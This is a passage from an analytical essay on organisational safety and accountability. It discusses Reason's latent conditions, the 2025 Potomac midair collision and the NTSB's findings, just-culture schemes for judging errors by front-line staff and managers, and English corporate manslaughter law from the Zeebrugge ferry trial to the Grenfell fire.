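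The best evidence on inspections measures their effect on injuries, not how well they predict injuries. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so researchers could compare them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, found 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs at the inspected workplaces. Because the selection was random, the difference can't be explained by inspectors visiting better employers. The result supports Reason's advice to look for weaknesses before accidents, though again only for ordinary injuries.

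Audit scores are weaker evidence because audits often assess documents. A company with a written procedure for every hazard may score well even if no one follows them. CASA's audits of Qantas were similarly limited because they overlooked how the airline made decisions.

Reason also wanted frontline staff to make such assessments themselves. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he proposed a rating that a nurse or junior doctor could make in a few seconds before a task. It has three "buckets": their own state, the context and the task. They score each from 1 to 3 for how much in it is likely to provoke an error, and a total between 6 and 9 should cause alarm.

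His example is a teenager in Nottingham who died in 2001 after doctors injected the drug vincristine into his spine. The doctor supervising the injection had been in his post for three days and was not supposed to do clinical work for two weeks. No senior colleague was on hand, and the patient had arrived unannounced. The doctor could see all of this beforehand. Reason acknowledged that full buckets do not guarantee an unsafe act and that nearly empty ones do not ensure safety. The rating is therefore like the weakness in the invented industry. A high score may be a sensible reason to stop and fetch a colleague even if most high scores lead to nothing.

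### The collision over the Potomac

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner arriving from Wichita collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) presented the final report's analysis to a Senate committee.

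The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct approach, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The route was not designed to keep helicopters and airliners apart. The FAA's chart did not mention this, and three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed that it was.

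There were active failures too. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said that he had the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, which the controller approved. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked those words. The controller had 12 aircraft on his frequency and was handling both airliners and helicopters, although his supervisor had enough staff to split the job.

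Unlike the directors of Townsend, the FAA had years of measurements of the danger. KBIA (2025) reported the NTSB's count of 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, among 944,179 commercial flights. That is about 390 a month, or one for every 62 flights. Pilots also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters there between February 2020 and October 2024. In March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the FAA could have used the data at any time.

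The 15,214 figure counts every time aircraft came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, and many of these encounters were routine because a helicopter route ran under the approach to a busy runway. Only 85 (by coincidence the same number as the pilots' reports) were closer than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. That is about two a month, which is still a lot for passenger flights.

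Hindsight is a poor guide to whether anybody should have seen a collision coming. Until the accident, every one of those events had ended safely. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), records that the FAA and an analysis programme it ran with the airlines monitored collision risk across the country, and that Washington did not stand out. The analysts were using the right kind of indicator, but they pooled all traffic at each airport and never looked at helicopters separately, which hid the helicopter risk.

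A simple calculation with older radar data would have been more informative, and it did not require a collision to have happened first. From January 2018 to February 2025, airliners and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times, so halving the distance cut the number by a factor of about 12. If each further halving did the same, three more would give about 0.2 encounters within roughly 60 feet over the seven years, or one every few decades. This extrapolation is crude. Pilots who can see each other will steer apart, which should make very close encounters rarer, but at night they may not see each other at all. Even so, one near-collision every few decades at a single airport, involving an airliner full of passengers, would have justified moving a helicopter route.

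The Washington case also avoids a problem with Reason's test, which is that midair collisions are too rare for one airport's records to show a link between indicators and accidents. Two aircraft must come close before they can collide, so the link doesn't depend on a correlation. Indicators that are physical steps towards a disaster, such as near-collisions or releases of flammable vapour, need less statistical support than more distant ones, such as staff attitudes.

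Audits did worse. In November 2024, two months before the accident, an Army inspection rated the safety management of the helicopter's battalion as 94% compliant. The NTSB could not find out how the inspectors had arrived at the score. The brigade above the battalion had no programme for analysing flight data, so it did not know that its helicopters often exceeded the maximum heights on these routes. No one there had filed a report about a near-collision around Washington. The Army's own survey that autumn found worry among the battalion's staff about maintaining old helicopters for missions they were not allowed to fail, which was probably a real weakness but a different one from the height and near-collision problems.

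### Failing to detect and failing to act

Investigators often say that an organisation "missed the warning signs", which can mean two different failures. One is a failure to detect a latent condition, because the information doesn't exist or nobody examines it. The other is a failure to act, when somebody with the power to change things learns of the condition and leaves it alone. Better indicators help only with detection. Both failures happened at Washington, in different offices.

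| Who | What they had | What they did with it | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army brigade | No analysis of flight data, no near-miss reports | Nothing to respond to | To detect |
| FAA analysts | Radar data and automatic reports of close encounters | Pooled all traffic, and checked mainly whether controllers had kept the rules | To detect |
| FAA managers | Proposals from the tower to move Route 4 | Did not adopt them | To act |

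The middle row shows that an organisation can collect data and still miss a hazard. An FAA system generated 874 automatic reports of possible danger around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period.

Controllers in the tower recognized the danger without a database. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area where the two aircraft collided in 2025. In response, a working group of controllers proposed that the FAA move or abolish that part of Route 4, and they proposed moving it again in later years. Members recalled that higher management gave little explanation of why nothing was done. The group also asked for "hotspot" warnings on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for movement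 on the ground.

Reason borrowed from Ron Westrum a classification of what organisations do with unwelcome safety information.

- *Denial* takes two forms. In suppression, managers punish or dismiss the person who brings the news and remove it from the record. In encapsulation, they keep the person but dispute or deny what he has seen.
- *Repair* means admitting the problem but treating it as local. Managers discipline or move the operator, or modify the one piece of equipment.
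- *Reform* means admitting that the problem is general. Managers either act on it everywhere or rethink the system as a whole.

Townsend's manager was practising encapsulation when answering a request for lights by saying that the company already paid a man to shut the doors. Whoever refused the hotspots was doing more or less the same, except that nothing in Homendy's account shows the FAA disputing the danger. The FAA rejected that remedy on a point of chart-making and left other proposals unanswered. Westrum's scheme has no separate category for silence, which may be the most common response and is harder to challenge than a refusal because there are no stated reasons to dispute.

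Some evidence suggests that safety concerns were suppressed. One air traffic safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final, and she described being harassed for resisting unsafe practices. But controllers at Washington filed 520 voluntary safety reports between 2011 and August 2023 and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. The bigger problem there was getting anyone to respond to the reports.

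Reason took three kinds of response from Westrum: denial, repair and reform. After the collision, the FAA made repairs by closing the dangerous stretch of Route 4 and reassigning the tower's managers. It began to reform by searching for similar conflicts around other airports with helicopter routes. That analysis left out Washington, but the FAA has since told the NTSB that it analysed Washington separately. In December 2025, it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes the best organisations as ones that generalise from a failure instead of localising it. By that standard, the FAA began to do well about twelve years after the near-collision of 2013.

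A favourable assessment of an organisation's safety goes out of date. In his 1990 article, Reason counted the FAA's air traffic control system among the best kind of organisation, the kind that sets itself safety targets beyond ordinary expectations. He described colleagues gathering silently behind the screen of a controller who had an unusually large number of aircraft and pointing at the danger spots. In 2025, a controller who had felt "a little overwhelmed" a few minutes earlier worked on with the two jobs still combined. In 2023, the tower had also dropped a rule that supervisors record when and why they combined them. The research Reason relied on may still have been right about the 1980s, and he was describing a whole system, not one tower.

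The NTSB's summary of the case, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes both kinds of failure in the probable cause: the FAA's failure to review its routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. Many of the 50 remedies it lists concern equipment, training or procedures. Several would improve detection, including a public database of close encounters and a programme to monitor the flights of Army helicopters. Fewer concern the failure to act, mainly an audit of the FAA's safety management and an independent review of its safety culture. None requires managers to answer a safety proposal from front-line staff in writing and by a fixed date. Such a rule would cost little, and managers would have to sign a decision instead of leaving a proposal unanswered.

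The NTSB can only make recommendations, so its proposals depend on the same willingness to act. On 27 July 2026, six months after the board adopted its report, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all 50 recommendations be carried out.

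## Just culture: what front-line staff still answer for

Organisations often learn about latent conditions only because front-line staff report mistakes, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. Reason's theory also seems to give staff an excuse for their mistakes. If a manager's staffing decision led to a nurse's error, it isn't obvious why the hospital should be allowed to discipline the nurse.

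In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) thought a "no-blame" culture "neither feasible nor desirable". A few unsafe acts are reckless or malicious, and front-line staff usually know who the habitual rule-benders are. If managers let these people off, their colleagues lose faith in the disciplinary system and may get hurt. Reason instead proposed a just culture, in which an organisation encourages people to report errors but makes clear which behaviour it will not accept.

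Every act has causes, so discipline can't be justified on the ground that nothing influenced the person. James Reason relied mainly on intention. A tired nurse doesn't choose to misread a label, but a nurse who drinks on duty chooses to drink, even if long shifts helped drive her to it.

### The decision tree of 1997

Reason arranged his questions as a decision tree, which an organisation applies to one unsafe act at a time after an accident or a serious near miss.

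| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | Sabotage or similar, probably a matter for the courts | Next question |
| Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if it was for a medical condition | Next question |
| Was the person knowingly breaking a safety procedure? | Possible reckless violation if the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a system-induced violation | Next question |
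| Could a comparable colleague have done the same? (the substitution test) | Blameless error; go to the last question | System-induced error if training, selection or experience was deficient; otherwise a possible negligent error |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Still blameless, but needs training or counselling | Blameless |

The question about substances allows for degrees of fault. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an altitude of 7,500 feet as 5,000 and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew came out of cloud a little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain reacted in time to avoid a crash. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason thought this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

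He drew his clearest line between those two kinds of drug use. He treated everything from the co-pilot's case to the possible negligent error as a grey area, and the remaining categories as blameless. He estimated, from "experience" alone, that the blameless categories covered perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts.

None of the questions concerns how much harm resulted. A nurse whose patient recovers from a wrong dose should therefore be judged the same way as one whose patient dies. This is fair, because the difference in outcome is often luck, but hindsight bias makes it hard to do.

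### A nurse's error on a short-staffed night

The night nurse at the invented hospital misread a dose and killed a patient, but she meant no harm and had taken no drugs. Suppose she also knew that the hospital required two nurses to check every dangerous dose, but went ahead alone.

How much blame she deserves now depends on whether she could have followed the rule. If no other nurse was within reach and the patient couldn't wait, Reason would have called her act a system-induced violation and blamed the system more than her. If a colleague on the next ward could have come in two minutes, she may have been reckless. Her misreading was still accidental, but Reason judged a slip more harshly when the person was knowingly breaking a rule, because rule-breaking makes errors more likely and their consequences worse.

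If the hospital had no such rule, the nurse faces the substitution test. Suppose she passes, but her file shows two earlier errors. Reason would still have held her blameless for this one, but he would have wanted further training or a conversation about a different job, because he believed some people are consistently more absent-minded than others. A manager should be cautious about judging her by the number of errors. As with accident proneness, some careful nurses will have three errors by chance, particularly if they work more than their share of short-staffed nights.

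### The substitution test

Reason took the substitution test from Neil Johnston. Investigators consider whether someone else with comparable qualifications and experience would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. Johnston thought that if the other person would probably have done the same, blame would only obscure the faults in the system.

Reason also gave the test in two other forms, without commenting on the difference. In one, the investigator asks the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same. In the other, which goes with the decision tree, the question is whether a well-motivated and equally competent person could have made, or has made, the same kind of error.

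These versions can give opposite results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse working in these conditions misreads one dose in 200. A replacement would almost certainly have read that dose correctly, so the nurse fails Johnston's version. But no honest colleague could be sure of never making the error, so she passes the other two. Nearly every slip would fail Johnston's version if it were taken literally, because slips are rare even in bad conditions. Reason can't have wanted that, since he regarded slips and lapses as generally the least blameworthy errors. The other two versions are so lenient that few errors would fail them. A more useful question is whether a competent colleague would have taken more care, whatever the result.

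Even when everyone agrees on its wording, the test can clear a person without addressing the hazard behind the error. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer for the drug that reverses paralysis and took the paralysing drug instead. The two vials lay side by side, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. The patient came to no harm. When he told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same mistake and knew about the danger, but nobody had spoken up. He passes the test easily, but his colleagues' answers show only that the error was common, and the drawer was as dangerous as before.

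The mechanics at Eastern Air Lines who signed for seals they hadn't fitted might also have passed the test, if their colleagues did the same. A hospital or airline that stops investigating once the individual passes will miss the latent condition the test has revealed. SKYbrary's *Safety and Justice* describes an alternative scheme for dealing with rule-breaking, which sensibly begins with a "Routine test" of whether the behaviour is common practice.

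The test can also wrongly fail some people. Reason's example was the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster of 1988. A properly trained technician would not have worked as he did. But he was hardworking, largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason classed his act as a system-induced error.

### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an American aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, developed a disciplinary tool that several US airlines used in maintenance. Hospitals now often use a simpler scheme associated with him, which has three categories:

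- Human error is an unintended slip, lapse or mistake. The manager should console the person and look at the system.
- At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk when the person doesn't recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. The manager should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is a conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It calls for discipline.

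Marx mainly asks whether the person knew about the *risk*, whereas Reason, when judging violations, asks whether the person knew about the *rule*. The Eastern mechanics knew that the work card required new seals, and the instruction was correct and easy to follow. Under Reason's decision tree, their actions could be classed as a "possible reckless violation", unless signing the card had become so automatic that they no longer thought about it. Under Marx's scheme, their behavior was at-risk and called for coaching, because the detectors had always come with seals already fitted and the mechanics saw no danger.

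Marx's approach seems better for routine shortcuts, since punishing someone for a danger they never noticed doesn't teach them to notice it. But the approach also gives staff a reason to claim ignorance. A manager then has to decide whether a nurse who skipped a check must have known it was dangerous, and after a death it is easy to think she must have.

### Who draws the line

Dekker argued that the critical question is who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that the designers of such schemes are wrong to concentrate on where it falls. In his view, people attribute culpability afterwards, from their own position and with their own interests. It is not a property of the act, like the size of the dose.

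He went through the decision tree's questions to show that each requires a further judgement. Somebody has to decide what the person intended and what counts as proof. Calling a departure from procedure a "violation" implies that the worker was wrong and the rule right, although people often have to adapt rules to get the work done. Training that looks deficient to one expert may look better than the industry standard to another. Legal definitions of negligence have the same problem, because they depend on words like "reasonable" and "prudent".

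An employer's decision about blame also doesn't bind anyone else. In 2006 prosecutors charged a Wisconsin nurse with criminal neglect after she gave a 16-year-old in labour an epidural painkiller through a vein instead of penicillin, and the girl died. The nurse had already lost her job and now faced a possible six years in prison. Dekker considered others who might decide such cases, such as a judge who screens prosecutions, a prosecutor who works within the regulator, or a professional disciplinary board. Each has drawbacks. For instance, a regulator may have contributed to the accident through poor oversight, and a profession may scapegoat one member to keep outsiders from interfering.

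Facts still limit where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct can be drawn. A blood test can show whether a pilot was drunk, and staffing records can show whether a hospital had a second nurse on duty. Dekker's argument applies mainly to Reason's grey area, where most of the disputes are. It supports deciding in advance who will judge such cases and including peers of the person involved, preferably without telling them the outcome. Dekker also advised that the person's own manager should not necessarily be the first to deal with an incident.

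### The restorative alternative

Dekker distinguished two kinds of accountability. Backward-looking accountability means finding an offender and imposing a penalty, while forward-looking accountability means deciding what to do about the problem and who must do it. He and others later developed this idea into restorative just culture. Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024) explain in *Restorative Just Culture* that people who use this approach ask how an incident has affected everyone involved, what those people now need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. Those affected include "second victims", staff who suffer after taking part in an accident.

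For the night nurse, this would mean one or more meetings. The family would hear what happened and could question the hospital. She could say what she did, express remorse and get support. The hospital would have to say what it would do about lone working and who would be responsible for doing it. She would still be accountable, but that would mean giving an account and helping to put things right.

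One European airline lets pilots replay a puzzling flight from its recorded data and discuss it with others. It promises beforehand not to open any other safety or disciplinary investigation into that flight. Such promises are easiest to make when nobody has been hurt. In a military case that Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues studied, shocked leaders quickly and wrongly labelled students who had shared offensive images as right-wing extremists. Leaders may also feel they must punish somebody to look decisive.

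The restorative approach works less well for people who keep taking risks after the meetings. Reason's argument that dismissing such people protects their colleagues still applies, so an organisation needs ways to remove staff as well as to repair relationships.

### Does either approach work?

The best-supported claim is that punishment discourages reporting, though the evidence is thin. Dekker cited a 50% fall in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people, and pilots began disabling the recorders on their flights.

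British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident. Reason wrote that safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons at one airline, which was introducing a new reporting system at the time, so the promise may not explain them. Reports can also increase either because people become more honest or because more things go wrong, though the fall in serious reports makes the second explanation less likely.

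More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. In a Swedish study that Reason described, a reporting scheme produced more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in the accident rate. After training in how to recognise incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were no less frequent.

*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that gave 70 hospital head nurses in Cairo eight sessions on just culture, including Marx's three categories. The researchers questioned 400 staff nurses before and after it. The staff nurses' average score for keeping silent about problems fell from 31.8 to 19.7, on a scale from 9 to 45. But the study had no control group, and the researchers measured error reporting with a questionnaire, not by counting reports. Their table of the head nurses' knowledge also covers only 50 of the 70. The study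 shows that nurses gave more encouraging answers after the programme, but not that patients were safer.

Evidence for restorative methods has similar weaknesses. According to *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, Turner and colleagues found that incident reviews produced recommendations in all 19 cases after a health service adopted such a framework, compared with 78.1% before. The average number of recommendations rose from 1.9 to 3.9, though this does not necessarily mean the recommendations were better. *The last resort*, a paper on disciplinary practice in a Welsh health board, mentions that Mersey Care, an English NHS trust, had fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports and less staff absence after adopting a restorative approach. Suspensions can be expected to fall when a trust asks its managers to suspend fewer people, so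 the changes in reports and absence are more informative.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues examined seven cases, five of them from the Dutch armed forces, and two of the three researchers had observed or facilitated the events. The team offered conditions for success as a hypothesis. A better test would introduce one of the schemes in randomly chosen hospitals and compare both reports and independently observed errors with those in other hospitals.

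### Protection for people who report

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* turned part of just culture into law for civil aviation in the European Union. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and certain other staff must report significant safety events within 72 hours. Employers may not use a report to penalise the person who made it or any colleague it names. National authorities must generally refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only because of a report.

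The two exceptions are wilful misconduct and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The threshold for the second exception is much higher than ordinary negligence, so most cases in Reason's grey area would be protected.

The protection covers only the use of reports, so an authority that learns of a controller's error from radar data is not bound by the rule on proceedings. National criminal law also takes precedence. The regulation partly answers Dekker's question about who decides. Each company must consult staff representatives and adopt its own just culture rules, and each country must appoint a body to which employees can complain if an employer breaks the rules on protection.

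### Do managers deserve the same tolerance?

If a nurse may make an honest mistake without punishment, it seems unfair to punish the manager who set her shifts for one. Managers also work under pressure from above, as Dekker pointed out, and investigators judge their decisions with hindsight. The European definition of just culture covers "front-line operators or other persons", which is wide enough to include managers. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union also asks governments not to prosecute officials who analyse safety reports for decisions that later prove wrong but were proportionate given the information available at the time.

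That is a good test for managers in general. The manager in the invented hospital passes it, while the Townsend manager who refused the indicator lights does badly.

The substitution test is less reliable for managers. Lights on the bridge were not yet compulsory, so managers at other ferry companies might well have refused them too, and Townsend's manager could have passed the test. Managers also have fewer of the excuses that protect front-line staff. The nurse had seconds and two patients in trouble, while a manager usually has days, can ask for advice and can change the decision later. It is reasonable to excuse managers' honest mistakes too, but to expect them to have taken more care before a mistake counts as honest. The FAA managers who left the controllers' proposals about Route 4 unanswered would have to explain why they gave no reasons.

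In practice, managers often receive more tolerance than front-line staff. In one case that Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe, a supervisor ordered a worker to send a badly packed and unlabelled load of dangerous goods by air. The worker objected six times, but the load went anyway. An inspector happened to be at the destination, and the authority issued the worker 15 fines of up to €1,500 each, which it later withdrew.

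Managers usually run the disciplinary process, so they seldom have to answer questions themselves. *Scoping Review of Restorative Justice in Academics and Medicine* describes a study of a company that had good results from just culture but abandoned it when openness threatened its managers' habit of making decisions in private. A scheme that covers managers therefore needs someone outside their line of command, such as a board member or a regulator, to ask what they knew and what they did about it.

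## When the organization is the accused: corporate manslaughter and public inquiries

A criminal court is outside an organization's chain of command, so it can hold managers responsible for a latent condition when their employer will not. English courts long struggled to hold the employer itself responsible, because serious crimes generally require a person's fault and a company has no mind of its own. Judges therefore applied the identification doctrine, under which a company commits such a crime only if somebody who is its "directing mind and will" commits it. In practice, that meant members of the board, according to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

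The House of Lords applied the doctrine strictly in 1971. A Tesco store had run out of washing powder packets at the advertised low price and charged a customer the full price. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The judges decided that the store manager was another person because he carried out the directors' policy but did not make it.

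### The ferry trial of 1990

Prosecutors charged the Herald's operator, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter over the Zeebrugge deaths. They also charged seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to senior managers ashore. Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, which lawyers had long disputed. In October 1990, part-way through the trial, he directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

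The case against the company required at least one senior defendant to have been reckless, which at the time meant running an obvious and serious risk. Turner found too little evidence that a careful person in the same job would have seen an obvious risk of a ship sailing with her doors open. Years of uneventful sailings helped the defence, and people accused of leaving a latent condition in place will often be able to point to a similar record.

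The prosecution also could not combine the smaller faults of several people, such as the pressure to sail early and the refusal of indicator lights. Sheen had been able to do so because an inquiry may criticise a company as a whole. In Turner's court, the company could be convicted only if one person senior enough to count legally as the company was guilty of manslaughter on his own. The men whose failures were clearest were too junior, and no senior man had done enough wrong by himself.

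Small companies were easier to convict under the doctrine. In 1994 OLL Ltd, which ran an outdoor activity centre, became the first English company convicted of manslaughter, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Its managing director ran the business closely enough for the jury to convict him too, and under the doctrine his guilt counted as the company's.

### The offence, element by element

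Parliament answered with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which came into force in April 2008. It covers companies, police forces, listed government departments, and partnerships that employ people. The prosecution has to prove four things:

- *A relevant duty of care.* The organisation must have owed the dead person a duty under the law of negligence, for example as an employer, as the occupier of a building or as the supplier of a service. The judge decides this, not the jury.
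- *A management failure that caused the death.* The cause must lie in the way the organisation managed or organised its activities. It need not be the only cause, so a sleeping crewman does not excuse a company that relied on him alone.
- *A gross breach.* The organisation's conduct must have fallen "far below what can reasonably be expected" of it in the circumstances.
- *A part played by senior management.* The way senior managers ran things must be "a substantial element" in the breach. Senior managers are people with significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running it.

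The only punishment is a fine, though a judge can also order the organisation to put things right or to publicise its conviction.

According to the official notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, liability no longer depends on the guilt of one or more individuals. Guy Bastable, a solicitor quoted in *Extract from an article on corporate manslaughter act 2007*, points out that a prosecutor can now add together the failings of several senior managers, which was impossible at the ferry trial.

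If the Act had applied in 1987, the prosecution could easily have proved that the company owed a duty to the Herald's passengers. The jury would have considered the company's refusal of the lights and its unclear orders as parts of one breach. The defence would have replied that the law did not require lights and that other ferry companies operated without them, which is relevant to what could reasonably be expected of Townsend. The prosecution would also have had to show that the people who turned down the requests were senior enough. Managers who decided how the whole fleet operated probably were, but the operations manager at Zeebrugge, who pressed for early sailings, might not have been.

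### How close this comes to punishing a latent condition

The jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, how seriously, and how great a risk of death this created. It may also consider whether there were "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. This wording resembles Reason's description of latent conditions. The Eastern mechanics' habit of signing for seals they had not fitted is an accepted practice of this kind.

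The power to order remedies also resembles Reason's advice. A judge can require an organisation to correct both the breach and any deficiency in its policies, systems or practices that the breach seems to indicate. In Reason's terms, the order can address a failure type as well as its token.

Many latent conditions still fall outside the offence. The manager of the invented hospital made a sensible choice about night staffing, so the hospital did not fall far below any reasonable standard. If the hospital were public, the prosecution might fail earlier, because a public authority's decisions on public policy, including the allocation of resources, create no relevant duty. The Act also excludes most duties that public authorities owe when carrying out statutory inspections. A British equivalent of CASA or the FAA could therefore leave a weakness in place for years without risking conviction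 for the deaths of passengers.

The offence also requires a death. A company that sent a ferry to sea a thousand times with no check on the doors would not commit corporate manslaughter unless a sailing killed somebody, which is a matter of chance. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 comes closer to punishing the latent condition itself, because a company can break it by exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Act also has no senior-management test.

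### The companies convicted so far

In February 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a firm with a handful of employees, became the first organization convicted under the 2007 Act. A trial pit had collapsed and killed a young geologist who worked for it. The court fined the firm £385,000, payable over ten years, and the judge accepted that this might put it out of business. The firm might well have been convicted under the old law too, since one director controlled it and had been at the site that day.

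Courts convicted a few dozen organisations over the next decade and a half, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. Most fines were in the hundreds of thousands of pounds. Alutrade, a metal recycler in the West Midlands, received one of the largest, £2 million, in 2022. Sentencing guidelines in force since 2016 set a range of fines that goes up to £20 million. In the more serious category, the starting point is £450,000 for an organisation with a turnover of up to £2 million and £7.5 million for one with a turnover above £50 million. Prosecutors took a large public body, Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, to trial over the death of a woman after a caesarean, but in 2016 the judge ruled that the trust had no case to answer.

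This record fits the view that the senior-management test has brought the old difficulty back. In a firm of ten people, the director who decides how to dig a pit is clearly senior management. In a firm with 300 sites, a site manager probably makes that decision, and one site in 300 is hardly a substantial part of the business. The prosecution then has to trace the death to people at head office, who may have contributed by setting too small a budget or leaving an audit unread. A large company can reduce its exposure to liability by delegating safety decisions downwards, though this is seldom a good way to manage safety.

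But the record has other possible explanations. Large companies may have better safety systems, so their fatal accidents more often come from local lapses. Prosecutors may also prefer health and safety charges in big cases, because they are easier to prove and carry heavy fines. After the Hatfield rail crash of 2000, a manslaughter case against the maintenance contractor Balfour Beatty collapsed under the old law, but the company was fined £10 million for health and safety offences, reduced to £7.5 million on appeal. Separating these explanations would require comparing the fatal accidents that prosecutors considered but did not charge.

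### Wider attribution in 2026

Parliament has since loosened the identification doctrine for other crimes. Since 29 June 2026, under the Crime and Policing Act, a company has been liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. As Mondaq's *Significant Broadening Of UK Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) explains, a 2023 Act had already introduced this test for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. The definition of a senior manager is close to the one in the 2007 Act and depends on what the person does, not their title.

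The company can be guilty even if it did not benefit from the crime, and having reasonable procedures in place is no defence. Slaughter and May therefore warn that even a company with exemplary controls could be guilty because of one rogue manager. This is nearly the reverse of the 2007 Act, under which liability depends on how the organisation was managed.

| Rule | Whose conduct counts | Must one person be guilty? | Offences covered |
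|---|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | A directing mind, usually a director | Yes | Crimes requiring fault |
| 2007 Act | Senior managers, taken together | No | Corporate manslaughter |
| 2026 Act | A senior manager | Yes | All, from 29 June 2026 |
| US federal rule | Any employee acting for the company's benefit | Usually | Federal crimes |

The ferry prosecution would have failed under the new rule too. The rule widens the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, but one of them must still have committed the crime. It probably does not affect manslaughter, since the 2007 Act abolished companies' liability for the common-law offence. Its effect on other crimes is uncertain, since prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version by July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability And Senior Manager Attribution*.

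### Boeing and the American rule

American federal courts attribute crimes to companies much more easily. A company is liable for a crime that an employee at any level commits in the course of the job, provided the employee meant to benefit the company.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. This reliance on one sensor was a latent condition, built into the design and harmless until a sensor failed.

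In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge was that two of the company's technical pilots had concealed information about the software from the FAA while the agency was deciding on pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the case. A jury acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. After prosecutors accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, it agreed in 2024 to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. He dismissed the case in November 2025 at the prosecutors' request.

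So prosecutors could easily treat the pilots' conduct as Boeing's, but the crime was the pilots' deception, and the design mattered to the case mainly because they had concealed it. Under the British offence, a jury would have considered how Boeing organised its engineering and safety reviews, but the prosecution would have had to prove that senior managers played a substantial part. The American rule makes a company liable for the acts of identifiable people, often quite junior ones, and leaves most latent conditions to regulators and civil courts.

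### Grenfell

The largest test of the 2007 Act may come from the Grenfell Tower fire in west London, which killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The fire started in a kitchen and spread up the outside of the tower through combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the disaster followed decades of failures by government, regulators and companies.

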